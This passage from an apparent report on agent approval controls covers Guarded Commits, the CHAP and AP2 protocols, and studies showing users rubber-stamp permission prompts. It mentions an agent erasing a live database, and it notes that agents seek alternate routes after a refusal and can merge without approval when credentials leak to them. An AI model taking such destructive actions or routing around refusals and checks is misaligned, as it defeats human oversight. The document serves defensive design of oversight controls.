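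To check the score file, a program must hash the file itself as well as compare the intent with the approval. The intent contains the file's old hash, and that text stays the same when someone edits the file. A program that compares only the intent with the approval will therefore find a match and publish the new score.

The stop rule follows from the slides' advice on failed checks. If anything has changed since the instructor's approval, the program publishes nothing, reports what it found and prepares a new intent for the instructor. This delays 119 unchanged grades, but the hash can't show whether the one changed grade corrected a typing error or failed a student.

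After publishing, the program writes a receipt with the hash of the intent, the approver, the nonce, the rechecked conditions and the IDs of the records in the course system. The program also compares the predicted result with what the course system now contains, because the agent's report isn't evidence.

### How Guarded Commits controls the action

None of these checks helps if the agent can publish the grades without them. UT Austin cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent with production credentials erased a company's live database.

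In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) present a design that requires approval before an agent can act. "Commit" here means carrying out an irreversible action, in Git or elsewhere. They note that before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub typically also held the login session that authorised it. Now the agent's process may hold that credential while a human reads the diff elsewhere.

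For Alice's review of the agent's pull request, the design works like this:

1. A transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy and notes how far the ledger currently extends. The ledger is a list of decisions to which the system can only add.
2. A validator examines the plan, a map of the workflow's steps and branches. Every route to the merge must include the right kind of approval.
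3. Alice sees a stored snapshot of the evidence, such as the diff, the test output and the repository's policies. The snapshot is content-addressed, and the system also records which version of the display software she used.
4. Alice approves, edits or rejects the change, and the system adds her decision and the evidence to the ledger.
5. A component called the adapter checks the record and performs the merge.

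The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

- **Path:** The steps that actually ran match a route in the plan and include the approval required for that route. An approval from another branch of the workflow doesn't count, and the language model never supplies the list of steps.
- **Policy and ledger:** Whoever or whatever made the decision used the policy version and the part of the ledger fixed at the start.
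- **Artifact:** The content that the adapter is about to use has the hash in the approval.
- **Reuse or automation:** If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaced a fresh review, it meets its own tests.

When Alice edits the agent's work before approving it, the record contains three hashes:

```
H_pre     the agent's version
H_Δ       Alice's edit
H_post    the result of applying her edit to the agent's version
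```

The system applies Alice's edit before it writes the record, and the adapter accepts only content with hash H_post. The agent's original therefore fails the check, as does any later change to Alice's version. Someone reading the record years later can also tell what Alice changed.

Credential confinement, the rule that only the adapter holds the credential for the action, makes all this enforceable. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the transaction manager can issue a short-lived token for one transaction and one artifact, a network filter can block the agent from the merge service, or a sandbox can keep the credential out of the agent's reach. They leave the implementation to each team, and they note that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands where the user's credentials are reachable. If a team installs the ledger but leaves a merge token in the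 agent's environment, it gets good records, but the agent can still merge without approval.

Network failures make it harder to ensure that an approval is used only once. If the connection drops after the adapter sends a request, the adapter may not receive a response showing whether the action happened. It retries with an idempotency key, a value derived from the approval record that lets the outside service recognise a repeated request. If the service ignores the key, the action may happen twice.

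The design assumes that the manager, validator, adapter and ledger service can all be trusted. It also handles only one decision-maker per approval, so it can't yet express SLSA's two-party review. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the design with agent tools, policy checkers and workflow engines, and found none that supported all four conditions without extra work. The comparison doesn't include gittuf, which already ties approvals to content and preserves old policies.

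### What replaying old decisions showed

To save reviewers' time, the design can also reuse an earlier decision if the policy is the same, the situation matches exactly after normalisation and the first reviewer's authority is still valid. Each reuse creates a new ledger record that points back to the original decision.

To find out how often this might happen, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 public records of people reviewing machine-made work. The disagreement figures give the share of all records where the replayed decision differed from the human one:

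| | Agent-written pull requests | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided by exact matching | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided by matching and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

For pull requests, a match requires the same repository, policy, normalised diff, and test and scan results. Only about 300 cases matched. Adding an automatic rule for changes that touch only documentation raised the total to about 2,800 avoided reviews. In around 1% of those, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's decision. This is a useful reduction, but more than nine in ten pull requests would still have needed human review. The public records also contain no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the full design might allow even fewer exact matches.

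The rule for translations skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed some basic checks. In about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped, its decision disagreed with the human one. Translators had often smoothed the wording or moved phrases, which the checks didn't cover. The ledger made it easy to trace the problem to this rule. A disagreement doesn't prove that the rule was wrong, since human reviewers make mistakes too, but the rate is too high to justify using the rule to skip reviews.

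The software passed its technical tests, but they were fairly easy. It reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 records that included an artifact. This shows that the records were consistent but doesn't show that they would resist tampering. The validator judged all 999 artificial plans correctly, accepting the sound ones and rejecting those with a deliberate fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test a live deployment, an agent's attempts to get around the adapter, or whether a reviewer's screen accurately displayed the stored evidence.

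### A shared log and a signed purchase

Two published protocols also tie approvals to content, but they enforce them in different places.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, draft version 0.2, June 2026) defines a general format for work that people and agents share. A service called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds accepted ones to a log. If a support agent drafts a reply and Alice rewrites a paragraph before approving it, the log records the hash of the draft, her edit, the final text and her reason. An optional field records whether she only improved the wording or replaced the agent's decision, which helps a team tell whether the problem was the agent's writing or its judgement.

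CHAP optionally has each participant sign a standard form of their messages, so the coordinator can't forge Alice's approval. To prevent replays, the coordinator rejects any message whose ID it has already seen or that doesn't link to the latest log entry.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers only purchases. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, where work on the specification continues, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present:

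1. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price, and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a program without a language model, which shows it to the user.
3. If the user agrees, the trusted surface returns two signed mandates, one for the shop and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout.
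4. The shop and the payment companies check their mandates before they complete the purchase.

The hash covers the whole checkout, while Europe's dynamic linking covers only the amount and payee. UCP also has the shop compare the approved items and totals with the current session. It defines separate errors for an expired mandate and for one that belongs to a different checkout.

AP2 restricts access to the signing key, much as Guarded Commits does for the credential. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a company that signs mandates for its users to ensure that the agent can't read the key or use it without the trusted surface.

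A user who won't be present can instead sign an "open" mandate that sets limits on a later purchase. In AP2's example, the agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9 from one named shop within an hour. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, which the open mandate names. The shop then checks the purchase against every limit and must reject the purchase if there is a limit it doesn't recognise.

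Single use is less secure here. AP2 forbids the agent to present a second open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, so that the agent can't approve several purchases with the same mandate. But this rule applies to the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The main specification's verification steps for shops and payment companies don't mention checking whether a mandate has already been used.

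| | CHAP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved content | Any draft, decision or other record | One purchase, or limits on a later one |
| Signature | Optional | Required |
| Protection against repeats | The coordinator rejects repeated messages | For open mandates, a rule that the agent must follow |
| Who can refuse | The coordinator, for messages in the workspace | The shop and the payment companies, for the purchase itself |

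AP2 is the stronger barrier because the companies that complete the purchase check the approval themselves. CHAP records more about why a person changed something, but it doesn't by itself secure outside tools or their passwords, so an agent with direct access to them could presumably act without going through the coordinator. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

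### How people answer permission prompts

Published figures suggest that careless approval is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

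The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the damage, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

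Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information.

One example from that study is a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits running whatever the script contains. A hash of the command wouldn't cover the script's contents, just as the intent in the grading exercise didn't cover later edits to the score file.

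Users tired of approval prompts often grant too much permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

### Exact approvals and limited grants

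Approving each exact action gives the clearest record, but it works badly if people face hundreds of requests a day. The alternative is to approve a group of actions for a limited time, as with AP2's open mandate. Some coding agents also offer this option. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer.

The safety of a grant depends on its limits. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* set limits such as emailing only addresses at one company or never touching files outside a project folder. With the researchers' system, they chose limited grants 3.5 times more often than with ordinary prompts, whose "Always Allow" option gave unrestricted use of a tool. The study was small, but it suggests many people will choose a narrower permission if the interface offers one.

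*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that permission given in advance may not fit a later situation. Even a narrow permission, such as one to email anyone at a company, can become unsuitable once the agent has a confidential file to attach. A short expiry reduces this risk, but it can't prevent a bad action within the permission's limits before it expires.

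*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way to complete a task after a refusal. If Alice's refusal applies only to the exact command she reviewed, it doesn't cover a slightly different one, which has a new hash. A rule against all actions of that kind works better for refusals, provided that a program outside the agent enforces it.

Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished pull request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that people engage with them, although some rejections may be about taste and not safety. Approving a plan doesn't determine exactly what the agent will produce, so people still need to approve the finished work.

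UT Austin offers a sensible way to divide the work, based on the consequences of an action and whether someone can undo it:

| Action | Default control |
|---|---|
| Reading files or logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Editing a private working copy or running tests | Automatic, with a diff and a cleanup |
| Opening a draft pull request | Notify someone |
| Sending email, publishing grades or deploying software | A person approves the exact action |
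| Deleting data or replacing a main security key | Two people approve, or someone uses a closely logged emergency procedure |

This leaves far fewer prompts, so reviewers are more likely to read the important ones. Automatic checks can handle much of the rest, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.
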